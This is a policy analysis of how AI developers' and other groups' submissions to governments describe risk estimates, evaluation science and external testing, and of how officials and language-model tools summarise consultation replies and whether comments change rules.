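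More importantly, the letter left out the range around METR's main estimate, a factor of 1.9. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and other defensible analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. An MP who read only the letter would not know that some of those analyses found hardly any acceleration. White also went straight from the findings to legislation proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which included a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and a figure of 1.1 would have made the case for it look weaker.

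Anthropic had instead leaned towards understatement in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged in its public Risk Report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version that METR read, Anthropic was less sure. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

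METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but also finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement was probably true, but the company had dropped the hedge, so a reader would be unlikely to guess how close the estimate was to the threshold.

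Anthropic went from "not yet" two in August to "around twice" in December. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, since the first covers only the effect of AI on research and the second covers improvement from all causes. Anthropic may also have learned something from METR. But each version suited its occasion, as the company was reporting on its own risks in August and its chief executive was asking for a law in December.

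Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic told METR that it had made the redactions to avoid helping other developers, and White accepted that they make the work hard to verify. On the day of the letter, the committee's chair, Byrne, asked for the full text in confidence by 11 December (*METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, 2026). Even the full text might not settle the matter, because METR found several plausible interpretations of much of the redacted evidence.

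White ended the letter by praising the company's work with the AI Security Institute on the safety of its models. Three months earlier, Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute for testing (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). Byrne had asked about METR, not the institute, so White had no duty to discuss it. But White chose to raise the partnership and left out the detail this committee would most have wanted, since the committee complains in its report that the government has no legal power to demand access to models.

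### Six predictions

Enough time has passed to check a few of the predictions made in submissions from 2023 and 2024. One is in Emerson's *Cambridge Language Sciences written evidence (LLM0053)*, and the others come from OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and CDT.

| Source | Prediction | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Near-future models will be significantly more capable | Borne out |
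| OpenAI, 2023 | The scale and severity of possible risks will grow with capability | Borne out for cyberattacks |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Capability and safety will keep improving in tandem | Undecidable |
| Emerson, 2023 | Chatbot use is already falling as the novelty wears off | Failed |
| Andreessen Horowitz, 2023 | Without open-source models, academics will be unable to take a meaningful part in developing large models | Undecidable |
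| CDT, 2024 | Broad regulation of open models based on speculative risks may undermine democratic values | Undecidable |

The first prediction was right, which was unsurprising. Narayan cites AI Security Institute tests in which the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024.

The same tests support the second prediction. Narayan adds that the newest models had mostly far exceeded the five-month trend, and a model that can complete longer cyber tasks could do more damage if misused. The tests do not measure how much damage criminals have done with AI. But OpenAI predicted only that the possible risks would grow, and in cybersecurity they clearly have.

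It is unclear whether OpenAI's third prediction has come true, because nobody agrees on how to measure safety. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee believes that the most capable models are advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks, which counts against the prediction. OpenAI could point to better safeguards and more testing, and both it and the committee could be right.

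Emerson was right that visits to ChatGPT's website fell in the summer of 2023, but wrong that users were losing interest as they discovered the technology's limits. If that were the cause, the decline should have continued. Instead, by OpenAI's count, ChatGPT grew from about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to 800 million in October 2025.

The last two predictions depend on conditions that were never met. Developers kept publishing open models, and the US government did not broadly restrict them. CDT also wrote that democratic values "may" be undermined, which would have been hard to prove wrong even if the government had imposed the restrictions. Submissions commonly warn about the effects of a policy, and if a warning helps to stop the policy, nobody can check whether it was accurate.

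The tally of two right, one wrong and three undecidable depends heavily on which predictions are included. OpenAI also predicted that models would increasingly handle images and sound as well as text, which its own products were already doing. Counting that prediction would raise the company's score without showing any foresight. Leaving out the undecidable cases would change the score from two out of six to two out of three.

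The selection is also lopsided, since half of the predictions come from one company and none comes from a group that campaigns about catastrophic risk. Someone could make such groups look bad by choosing one that expected a disaster by 2026, or look good by choosing one that expected AI agents to break into computer networks. Knowing the outcome makes either choice easy, and it also affects how generously people interpret a vague sentence.

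The Lords inquiry avoids much of this difficulty because it asked every respondent how large language models would develop over the next three years, a period that ended in the autumn of 2026. Emerson answered that question, as did Nyamande (2023) in *Capabilities and Trends of Large Language Models*, written for BCS, the computing profession's institute. Coldicutt and McGrath (2023) answered a related question about opportunities and risks over the same period in *How will AI large language models shape the future*.

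A researcher could collect every answer, hide the names and have one person write down what would make each forecast right or wrong. A second person could then score the forecasts. Many answers would probably still be impossible to score, because a respondent who wants to sound informed without being wrong has little reason to give a date or a number.

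## How do submissions argue about whether AI models can be tested?

Most proposals to regulate advanced AI rely on capability evaluations. A law might require a developer to test a model before release, to let outsiders repeat the tests, or to withhold the model if it does something dangerous. These duties achieve little if the tests don't work, so arguments about the quality of the tests are also about which rules are possible.

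### The "rigorous" and "nascent" claims

Several developers have built their safety frameworks on if-then commitments, in which the developer promises to add certain safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a certain level of capability. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) accuse companies of presenting these tests as rigorous science when defending their own frameworks, but calling the science "nascent" when a government proposes binding rules.

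Yew and Judge describe a loop. A company's promise to act on test results matters only if the tests can detect danger, so the company stresses how scientific they are. It then argues that the science is young and needs research more than legislation. Companies pay for some of that research, for example through a fund for independent safety researchers and Meta's grants to universities. The research makes the tests look more scientific, which makes the voluntary promises look sufficient, and binding rules continue to be put off for a few years. Yew and Judge compare this with the credit rating agencies, which were paid by the banks whose bonds they rated.

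Yew and Judge argue that companies can also use evaluations to keep regulation away, not that evaluations fail to protect people. They say companies present evaluations as both "rigorous" and "nascent". "Rigorous" is their own summary of the companies' frameworks, which they quote. Anthropic describes its evaluations as providing "strong evidence", and OpenAI describes investing in "science-backed" evaluations with "high precision and high recall". For "nascent", they rely mainly on a reply from OpenAI to a US request for comment, which they date to 2023, and on Anthropic's 2024 response to a Californian bill.

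### What OpenAI and Anthropic wrote

OpenAI's reply probably dates from 2024, because the docket number that Yew and Judge give belongs to the NTIA's consultation on open-weight models, which took comments that year. OpenAI had sent the NTIA a different reply in June 2023, so anyone looking for the "nascent" claim could easily open the wrong one.

In its *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), OpenAI called rigorous measurement of dangerous capabilities "essential" and listed several unsolved problems with outside assessment, such as how to choose assessors and what standard to hold a model to. It still supported licensing for the most capable future models, and suggested that the government could require licence holders to assess risks before release.

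OpenAI's later reply fits the charge better. Yew and Judge quote OpenAI as calling the science of AI risk evaluations "nascent" in that reply, where it also described its own safety framework as "a science-based approach" to assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. This example is stronger than Yew and Judge's version because they take the scientific-sounding language from framework documents that they date to 2025, and a company could say that the science had improved by then. OpenAI could not say that about two passages in the same document.

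To illustrate the framework, OpenAI cited its study of whether GPT-4 could help people create biological threats, which it described as having "concluded that it poses no significant marginal risk". This appears to be OpenAI's trial with 100 participants, which was inconclusive and could not rule out a modest effect. "Significant" may have its statistical meaning here, but an official would probably read it as "important" and conclude that the trial had found no effect.

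Yew and Judge quote a letter from Anthropic about SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to write and follow safety protocols for models that cost over $100 million to train. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sent the letter to the state's governor, Gavin Newsom, in August 2024, and it was not a reply to a consultation. Yew and Judge write that Anthropic treated the "nascency" of evaluations as a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

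Anthropic (2024) called AI safety as a whole "nascent", and the sentence that Yew and Judge quote begins "On one hand". Anthropic then argued that the field's youth also showed "the benefits of pushing AI companies to invest in developing this science". The passage comes from a list of the bill's main advantages, and Anthropic thought the bill would provide this push. It concluded, with some uncertainty, that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

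Yew and Judge quote the second half of the passage later in their paper but don't explain that Anthropic was praising the bill. This resembles the "tweezers" method that Ulucanlar and colleagues found in tobacco submissions.

They would have found better evidence in a letter that Anthropic sent a month earlier to the chair of a California Assembly committee. Anthropic (2024) reported that it had applied its safety framework to two product launches and found it "an effective means of managing the risks" of increasingly capable models. A page later, it called AI safety "a nascent field" and opposed a provision that would let the state sue developers for large penalties before any harm had occurred. It added that its first attempt to apply the framework had "uncovered many ambiguities".

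Little evidence supported the claim that the framework was effective. Anthropic wrote in the same letter that present-day systems were mostly not yet capable of catastrophic harm. Two launches of such systems could show that staff could follow the framework without too great a burden, but would be weak evidence that it prevents catastrophes.

### What an imperfect test can justify

The two descriptions can both be true, because a test may be good enough to justify a closer look at a model but not good enough to justify a penalty. An invented example shows why. Suppose that 5% of models are dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones but also wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. Among 1,000 models, the results would be:

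| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Safe | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flagged models, or about 32%, are dangerous. The test flags nearly all of the dangerous models and only a small share of the safe ones, but safe models are so much more common that they still make up most of those flagged. If a regulator fined the developer of every flagged model, about two in three fines would fall on a developer whose model was safe.

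The test is still useful. A flagged model is about six times as likely to be dangerous as a model picked at random, and fewer than 1% of the unflagged models are dangerous, so someone with limited time should examine the flagged ones first. If a second test of the same quality were added, about 81% of the models flagged by both would be dangerous, but only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes. Two sets of questions about the same subject would probably give wrong results for the same models.

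Some measures, such as delaying a release, are stricter than a closer look but milder than a fine. Blocking all 140 flagged models would stop 45 dangerous releases and 95 safe ones. This is worthwhile if a dangerous release causes more than about twice as much harm as wrongly blocking a safe model, and anyone who fears a catastrophe will think the difference is far greater. So a test may well justify a compulsory delay even if it is too weak to justify a fine.

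The share of flagged models that are actually dangerous also depends on how common dangerous models are. If 20% of all models were dangerous, 69% of the flagged models would be dangerous, but if 1% were, only about 8% would. So two people who agree on how good a test is can still disagree about what a positive result means.

Nobody has reliable figures to put in such a table for real evaluations. To measure how many dangerous models a test catches, researchers would need a collection of models that they already know to be dangerous. Unlike the test in the example, real tests also provide stronger evidence when a model succeeds at a task than when it fails. If a model takes over a practice network, it certainly has that ability, although a real network might be harder. If it fails, the testers may have given it poor instructions or tools. In this sense "nascent" is a fair description, and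 a developer that uses the word should be equally careful about announcing that a model has passed.

### When the two claims conflict

The example answers part of the charge against companies, because someone can trust a test as a warning and still object to automatic penalties. But it is not an argument against compulsory testing. A law could require a developer to run the test, show the result to an official and investigate any warning. The developer would then be using the test as a warning, which is the purpose it says the test is good enough for.

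This defence mostly covers Anthropic's July letter. Anthropic mainly objected to penalties imposed before harm occurs, and accepted that the state should make companies publish safety protocols and punish companies that lie about them. Some of its smaller objections were also specific enough to check. For example, it pointed out that one clause might forbid outside testing of a model until the model had already been tested.

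However, Anthropic's proposed alternative has the same difficulty. Under it, a developer would share liability for a catastrophe if its protocol fell short of "best practices or relevant standards" in a way that contributed to the harm. A court would have to judge the protocol against best practices that Anthropic said did not yet exist. The court would know that harm had occurred and could investigate how, but it would still need a standard. Anthropic argued that best practices would emerge as companies experimented.

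A company contradicts itself if it uses a test to make a decision under its own framework but calls the test too unreliable for the same decision under a law. If a developer has promised to delay a model's release whenever a certain test flags it, making that delay compulsory would not change the number of false alarms. The developer may have other good reasons to object, such as slow officials or a legal text that will be out of date in a year. Those reasons concern the government's competence, and the submission should state them openly instead of calling the test unreliable.

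A developer also can't object that most alarms would be false if it says its tests already have "high precision" and "high recall". High precision means that most of the models a test flags have crossed the threshold, and high recall means that the test catches most of the models that have. The invented test has high recall, at 90%, but a precision of only 32%. OpenAI said it was investing in tests with both, so it may not have them yet, and an official should ask whether it does.

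OpenAI based its reassurance about biological threats on one early test, but in the same reply it told the government that such testing was in its infancy. To be consistent, OpenAI would have needed to say that the study did not find a clear effect and that the methods for finding one are new.

A company can also keep calling the science "nascent" indefinitely if it never explains what a mature science would look like. Anthropic did better than most, suggesting in its August letter that detailed rules might make more sense "in as little as 2-3 years", once best practices were better established. The earliest date in that range was August 2026.

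### Who should do the testing?

The argument became more concrete when the EU drafted its Code of Practice, because the drafts required some providers to bring in outside assessors. This requirement applied to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones.

Two detailed industry statements on whether AI models can be tested are lobbying papers that companies sent to German ministries, not consultation replies. Neither has a named author, but the German parliament's lobbying register identifies the senders. Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Regelungsvorhabens* (2025) shows that Microsoft's German subsidiary sent one paper to the economics ministry in April 2025, and its *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025) shows that Google's German subsidiary sent the other to the finance ministry in February 2025.

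Microsoft's paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, asks the drafters to make external assessment optional. It argues on legal grounds that the AI Act lets providers choose between internal and external testing. It also argues on technical grounds that evaluation science is "nascent", that there are few expert outside assessors, and that nobody has settled how to judge whether an external test is valid.

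The shortage of assessors is a real objection to a duty to hire them, but the state of the science is not enough by itself, because a company's own staff rely on the same science. Microsoft did not ask to stop testing its models internally. If both kinds of test are unreliable, an outside assessor still has the advantage of having less to lose from a bad result.

Microsoft suggested encouraging external assessment only if a model poses additional risks compared with existing ones, the provider lacks the expertise to assess them, and the provider can find a qualified assessor. A large developer would rarely admit to lacking expertise, so this could exempt the companies with the most capable models. Microsoft also objected to requiring formal qualifications for assessors, such as a PhD, because no one has shown that they predict good work. This is reasonable, but looser criteria would also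 make assessors easier to find, which weakens the complaint that they are scarce.

Elsewhere in the same paper, Microsoft opposed requiring providers to submit risk information early in a model's development. It argued that they should wait for the evaluations, which give "a much clearer and more useful look" at a model's risks. This is close to the double use that Yew and Judge describe, but the two statements are compatible, because a test can be much better than a forecast made before training ends and still be too immature for other purposes.

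In its short paper *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, Google objects that compulsory third-party assessment could expose intellectual property and create bottlenecks, but it does not question the science of evaluation. The sentence after this objection reads "Independent testing should be preferred". Google may have meant that the Code should encourage outside testing without requiring it, but an official could also read the sentence as support for the requirement Google had just criticised.

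Both of Google's concerns are practical, so the drafters could partly address them. For instance, assessors can work on the company's premises under a duty of confidentiality. A bottleneck is harder to avoid at first, but few people will train as assessors while hiring them is optional. A requirement to hire them that starts after a delay would give the market time to grow.

Trade bodies and think tanks made broader arguments. In 2024 the Center for Data Innovation's *Submission to the Multi-stakeholder Consultation ‘Future-Proof AI Act’* asked the EU to base the Code on "technical feasibility", starting with duties that companies could already meet and adding more as techniques improved. It does not discuss external evaluation. Under its approach, officials would avoid imposing impossible duties, but they would also compare their demands with what companies already do. A company that has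 never let outsiders test its models could then cite that practice as evidence that outside testing is not feasible.

After the Commission published the final Code in July 2025, the German trade association Bitkom (2025) welcomed its simplification but complained that its testing duties were very extensive and vaguely worded. Microsoft had objected that earlier wording was too prescriptive. Either complaint could be fair about a particular clause, but drafters would struggle to satisfy both, because making a vague duty clearer usually means prescribing more.

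Civil society groups asked which dangers providers must test for. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (March 2025), CDT objected that the draft's selected list of systemic risks left out discrimination and harm to privacy, although the AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers fundamental rights. Microsoft asked the drafters to shorten the list by removing harmful manipulation, arguing in part that manipulation depends on the finished product and is "especially difficult to measure at the model level".

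It makes sense not to require a test that nobody knows how to run, but if officials keep only the risks that have good tests, the list will reflect what researchers happen to have studied, and nobody will have much reason to develop the missing tests. As a compromise, Microsoft proposed moving manipulation to a part of the Code that would encourage providers to consider it.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), another campaign group, focused on secrecy, complaining that the third draft's transparency rules required providers to disclose only "contact details". When providers have to disclose less, everyone else depends more on external evaluators who have seen the results.

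Some objections concern narrower technical limits. Microsoft argued that tools for testing models in languages other than English are scarce, and asked that providers test only in the languages they claim to support. An official could check whether the tools are scarce by asking for a list of available tests. But scarcity doesn't fully justify Microsoft's request, because a model may work well in a language its developer doesn't officially support, and someone with bad intentions could use that language.

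### A sound objection and a weaker one

Submissions that say a requirement can't be met are sometimes right. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act required the data used to develop high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Companies and trade bodies objected that no large dataset is free of errors.

Simple arithmetic supports them. Checking a million records at ten seconds each would take about 2,800 hours, and the checker would make mistakes. Even if only one record in a thousand were wrong, a thousand errors would remain. Some records also have no single correct label. For example, two recruiters can disagree about whether an applicant showed leadership, and neither label is plainly an error.

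The final Act still requires data to be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete in view of the system's purpose. A careful developer can meet this requirement, but the new wording is harder to enforce because a developer and a regulator can disagree about what was possible.

An official could have accepted this objection without trusting the people who made it. It concerned a particular phrase, applied to every developer regardless of its methods, and required no confidential information. It also had an obvious fix that kept the rule's purpose.

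Google made a different argument about the same draft in 2021. According to Yew and Judge, it asked the EU to prioritize privacy-enhancing technologies, which let a company use data without seeing all of it. In one of these, federated learning, a phone might use its owner's messages to work out how a shared model should change, then send the company only the changes. Google argued that such methods would make it hard to show that a dataset met the Act's requirements, or to give officials direct access to it.

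This is technically plausible, since a company cannot search messages for errors if the messages never leave the phone. But the company partly created this obstacle by choosing that method, whereas no method would have made a large dataset free of errors. If officials accepted the argument in general, a developer could escape a duty by designing a system that cannot comply with it.

The privacy benefit is still real, so officials would have to decide how much inspection to give up for it and whether another check could replace what is lost. For example, a developer could examine data from volunteers, or test whether the finished system makes more mistakes about some groups of people than others. A fair exemption would cover only systems that need privacy-enhancing technologies, and would require a substitute check like these. Yew and Judge note that the final Act contains no explicit exemption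 for these technologies.

They also report Google's claim at two different strengths. In the introduction, they write that the technology would make compliance "difficult", but later they write that compliance "would not be possible" for certain systems. An official would respond differently to each version, since a difficult duty may need more time or money, while an impossible one needs an exemption or a new text. It is therefore safest to check Google's own wording.

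### Did the science change, or the politics?

By late 2026 some developers were asking for much of what they had earlier called premature. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside laboratories and let the government block risky training. He still opposed a general pause. Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed his call for a slowdown in September, but that was not an endorsement of this plan.

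Anthropic's position did not move in a straight line:

| Date | Statement | Condition of testing or safety science | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023) | No "robust and comprehensive process" for evaluating advanced systems | An auditing framework for government agencies to use |
| July 2024 | Anthropic's letter to the Assembly | A "nascent" field, but its own framework is "effective" | Almost no enforcement before harm |
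| August 2024 | Anthropic's letter to the governor | Still "nascent" | Cautious support for the amended bill |
| November 2026 | Amodei's proposal | – | Compulsory outside testing and power to block training |

In 2023 Anthropic argued that because the existing tests were weak, the government should help build better ones, but a year later it argued that the government should hold back because the field was still new. The same technical claim supported both recommendations, so it cannot have settled either policy by itself.

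A power to block training is about the strongest enforcement before harm that a government could have. The reversal is smaller than it looks because in July 2024 Anthropic made an exception for "imminent, catastrophic risks to public safety". If its leaders now think that such risks are close, they can support stronger powers without abandoning what they wrote.

Research on measurement only partly supports the change. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), also from November, estimates the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model fails half the time. That length was about one hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and METR estimates that the length now doubles about every 3.6 months.

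At that rate the figure would grow tenfold in a year, to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. To know how long a task takes a person, testers have to pay skilled people to attempt it, so each new generation of tests would cost far more than the last. Tests also stop showing which model is more capable once every new model passes them.

Testers have better methods than in 2024, but the models are outgrowing the tests, which supports one of the industry's older arguments. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* quotes Amodei in 2025 as saying that SB 1047's "precise tests" would have been too rigid and would have gone out of date. That describes the original bill better than the amended one, which, by Anthropic's own account in August 2024, left the details of the protocols to the companies. But he was right that writing particular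 tests into a law is generally risky. A law that requires outsiders to use the best current tests would go out of date more slowly.

The clearer change was in the evidence of danger, after the incidents with AI agents in the summer of 2026. In the invented example, increasing the share of dangerous models from 5% to 20% raises the chance that a flagged model is dangerous from 32% to 69%, even though the test is no better. A developer could therefore believe both that evaluation is still immature and that making it compulsory has become worthwhile. Anthropic had also warned in August 2024 that serious misuse might be possible within one to three years, which makes its later position look less like an improvised change of mind.

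The politics changed too. Anthropic already tests its models extensively, so a rule that forces its competitors to do the same would cost it relatively little. Amodei told KQED that Anthropic had remained profitable while following its own practices, and that other large companies could do the same. His statement is useful evidence that large developers can afford the testing, but he benefits if competitors have to pay for it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. His objection is about who gains from the plan and doesn't depend on how good the tests are.

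In 2026, Anthropic refused to submit its latest model to the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute was an outside tester ready to do the work, so a shortage of assessors does not explain the refusal. A company can, however, consistently want a rule for everyone and decline to take on the burden alone.

Both the risk and the politics probably contributed, but it is unclear from the published statements how much each mattered. Officials could learn more by asking each developer how often its tests miss a dangerous capability or raise a false alarm, and how those rates compare with 2024. If the tests are no more accurate than they were then, better measurement can't explain why compulsory testing became acceptable.

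## What happens to a claim after it is submitted?

Few of the people who decide on a rule read every submission. Other officials sort the submissions by subject and write a digest, which ministers or agency heads read. A technical claim can therefore change a second time, when officials who may have no stake in it summarize it. Whether the claim then affects the rule is much harder to establish.

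### From thousands of replies to one digest

Officials usually read a batch of replies, draw up a list of themes, assign each reply to one or more of them and describe each theme in a paragraph. This works well enough for opinions. If 300 people oppose a tax, an official loses little information by writing that many respondents opposed it.

The method works less well for test results. Suppose a submission reports the invented network test fairly, including Model A's six successes in 20 attempts and its five failures against monitoring software. An official might file this under "cybersecurity" and write that some respondents warned of AI models breaking into company networks. That summary omits the failures, the number of attempts and the name of whoever ran the test. One good test can be more useful than 300 opinions, but the official may leave it out if only one respondent mentioned it.

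Language models now do part of this work. The UK government's Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult, which proposes themes for each question and assigns replies to them. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues tested it on a Scottish Government consultation about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers (*Consult Evaluation*, 2025). DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that over 2,000 people or organisations replied and that officials also read every reply because this was the tool's first live use.

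Consult achieved an F1 score of 0.76, according to Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation*, a short summary of the results. The score combines the share of Consult's labels that matched the human reviewers' labels with the share of the reviewers' labels that Consult found. If the two shares were equal, about a quarter of Consult's labels would not match the reviewers', and Consult would miss about a quarter of the reviewers' labels. Some of these differences are not really mistakes, since people also disagree about which theme a reply belongs to.

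The mismatches had a negligible effect on the ranking of themes, which can happen when errors cancel out. If 50 replies about training wrongly end up under "cost" and 50 about cost end up under "training", both totals stay the same. That is good enough for measuring opinion, but not for an official who needs the one reply with a new test result, because no other reply can replace it. The median review took 23 seconds, presumably per reply, which is enough time to confirm a theme but not to compare a claim with its source. The Incubator was also evaluating its own product.

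In October 2025, Canada's federal industry department asked the public about a national AI strategy and received more than 64,600 answers from over 11,300 participants. It used several language models to clean and sort the answers, and staff checked the work at several stages. The department said it sorted at least 90% of answers successfully. A 10% error rate would mean about 6,500 missorted answers. According to BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation*, the department did not explain how it measured success or which prompts it used.

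The department's digest also did not include the number of people who held each view. It reported that respondents "strongly emphasized" the need for AI talent, which could describe 500 people or 5,000. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news outlet, therefore counted keywords in the published answers. Words about economic benefits appeared in 35.6% of the answers, words about harms in 34.6%, and words about productivity, which featured in the department's second major theme, in only 21%.

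BetaKit's method is also crude, because it would count someone who wrote that fears about privacy were exaggerated as mentioning a harm. But the department had published the data, which made BetaKit's recount possible and lets anyone else try a better one.

A digest can also hide who made a claim. In a 2024 consultation on the Canadian government's own use of AI, staff removed the names of people and companies from the replies before giving them to Microsoft Copilot, according to the Treasury Board of Canada's *Consultations on the AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service*. They also checked the resulting text. Removing names protects privacy, but it meant Copilot could not account for whether praise for a product came from the company selling it.

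Sorting replies is easier to check than summarising them. In 2025, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee ran the best-known test of whether language models overgeneralise when they summarise, comparing 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific papers. The models often turned a finding about the patients in one study into a statement about patients in general. Three of them did so in 26% to 73% of cases, and the models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as summaries by people to contain a broad generalisation. Asking the models for accuracy did not solve the problem. The models tested are now old and newer ones may do better, but nobody seems to have repeated the test on consultation replies.

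### What a verbatim quotation guarantees

One way to stop a model from rewording a claim is to make it copy the original. Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable by Design*, built a system that does this for 4,322 submissions on the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act. That is a consumer law about matters such as manipulative website design, not AI, but the researchers designed the system so that others could adapt it by changing the instructions to the model. It works as follows:

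1. Software converts attached PDFs to text, removes page numbers, repeated headers and footnotes, and splits the text into paragraphs.
2. A formula scores each paragraph from a PDF, and the system skips those with low scores. Replies typed into the web form, about 94% of the total, go straight to the next step.
3. A small OpenAI model, GPT-5 nano, reads each remaining piece of text separately. It assigns topics from a list of seven, or invents a topic if none of them fits.
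4. For every topic, the model must copy at least one passage exactly.
5. Software and a human reviewer merge similar invented topics, which reduced them from 1,458 to 224.

The system produced 15,368 topic labels and 20,951 quotations. An official can click from a topic to a quotation, then to the paragraph and the whole submission. Because the model could create new topics, it also identified concerns the Commission had not listed, such as payment companies refusing to serve legal businesses.

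The researchers checked the quotations against the source text and found a match for 99.1%, leaving about 190 unmatched. They accepted near matches, so a quotation missing a short word such as "may" could probably still count as a match.

A matching quotation guarantees that the submission contains those words, or very nearly those words, but not that the claim is true or that the topic label fits. Bertaglia and colleagues have not yet evaluated the labels systematically. The quotation may also be misleading, because they instruct the model to select the smallest exact quotation that clearly supports the topic. The model could copy "took control of a simulated company network" from the account of the network test and leave out the failures in the next sentence. The quotation would be accurate but have the same fault as the "tweezers" method in the tobacco submissions. An official can correct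 this by opening the full paragraph, but only if they have time.

Some evidence is lost before the model reads anything. Removing footnotes also removes the sources of many claims. The system scores each paragraph as 0.55 × length + 0.45 × letters − 0.35 × digits, with each part on a scale from 0 to 1, and normally skips any paragraph that scores below 0.5. This removes garbled tables, but it also makes test results more likely to be skipped. A short line of success rates might score 0.3 for length, 0.7 for letters and 0.3 for digits, for a total of about 0.38, which is below the cutoff.

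The risk is greatest for long technical submissions, because a fallback rule protects short documents. Bertaglia and colleagues acknowledge that the formula handles tables and itemised recommendations poorly. They also keep a record of every skipped paragraph, whereas Canada's industry department published no such record for its system.

Officials remain responsible for what a model does with the replies, judging by a recent US case. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) describes how government staff asked ChatGPT whether humanities grants related to diversity and then cancelled more than 1,400 of them. The government tried to distance itself from the chatbot's answers, but in May 2026 a federal court treated them as the government's own. The case did not concern public comments, but an agency that ignored a serious objection because a model had misfiled it would probably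 struggle to blame the model.

### Do comments change US rules?

Research on US rulemaking in general is much older than the AI consultations. Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, analysed over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that business comments influenced the content of final rules and that other comments did not. Business influence grew as the business share of comments increased.

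The number of comments seems to matter less. In *Lost in the Flood?*, Balla and colleagues (2022) studied mass campaigns, in which an organisation's supporters send identical or nearly identical comments. Tran and colleagues cite their paper as finding that such campaigns have little measurable influence. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* reports that the changes the Environmental Protection Agency made were consistent with 42% of the changes that groups requested in their own comments, compared with 26% of those requested in mass campaigns.

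Judge-Lord argues in *Chapter 5 Conclusion* that campaigns are most likely to influence agencies indirectly, by attracting members of Congress, and finds that coalitions with more members of Congress on their side win more often.

Whether an agency acts on a comment also depends on what the comment asks for. In *When Will They Listen?*, Shapiro studied rules with large economic effects and found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. They did so more than half the time when a comment asked only for clearer wording, and significantly less often when it asked for a change of policy. A company that points out an ambiguous definition of "model" is therefore more likely to get a change than one that asks the agency to drop a testing requirement.

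An agency may also discuss a comment at length without acting on it. In *Hearing, Not Heeding*, Love (2026) examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. As Tran and colleagues report, about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love attributes this to agencies wanting a record that will stand up in court.

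The EPA's process fits this explanation. According to EDGI's *What Happens to a Public Comment After It Is Submitted*, the agency's lawyers search comments for signs that the writer may sue and check that the agency's replies are well reasoned. But when an agency cites a comment without changing the proposed rule, the commenter has not always lost, because some commenters support the rule and want it left as it is.

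Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, used a language model to split EPA rules into separate obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty, and to match comments to them. Obligations that five or more commenters discussed changed 69.0% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the rest. Among obligations in the same rule, however, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Obligations were about as likely to change when the comments included opposition (62.3%) as when they included support (68.3%).

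Fan and Yao's most striking result is that at least 89% of the obligations the agency revised had drawn no comment that they could find. The comments in the study addressed only 684 of the 12,243 proposed obligations, but the agency revised more than 6,300. The researchers suggest that White House review, lawsuits, legal deadlines and the agency's own second thoughts also led to revisions.

The 89% is probably too high. More than half of all comments to the EPA consist only of an attached file, and the researchers recovered the text of just 1,634 attachments. Organisations often put their detailed arguments in attachments, so some obligations that seem to have drawn no comment probably did.

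Fan and Yao also found that software is bad at recognising important changes. Their program compared the wording of the two versions and classed 58 of the most discussed obligations as lightly edited. After two people read the texts, they put only 15 in that group. Changing a deadline from 30 days to 90 alters a single character but gives a company three times as long to comply. Anyone who measures influence on AI rules by comparing texts will have the same problem with phrases such as "where feasible".

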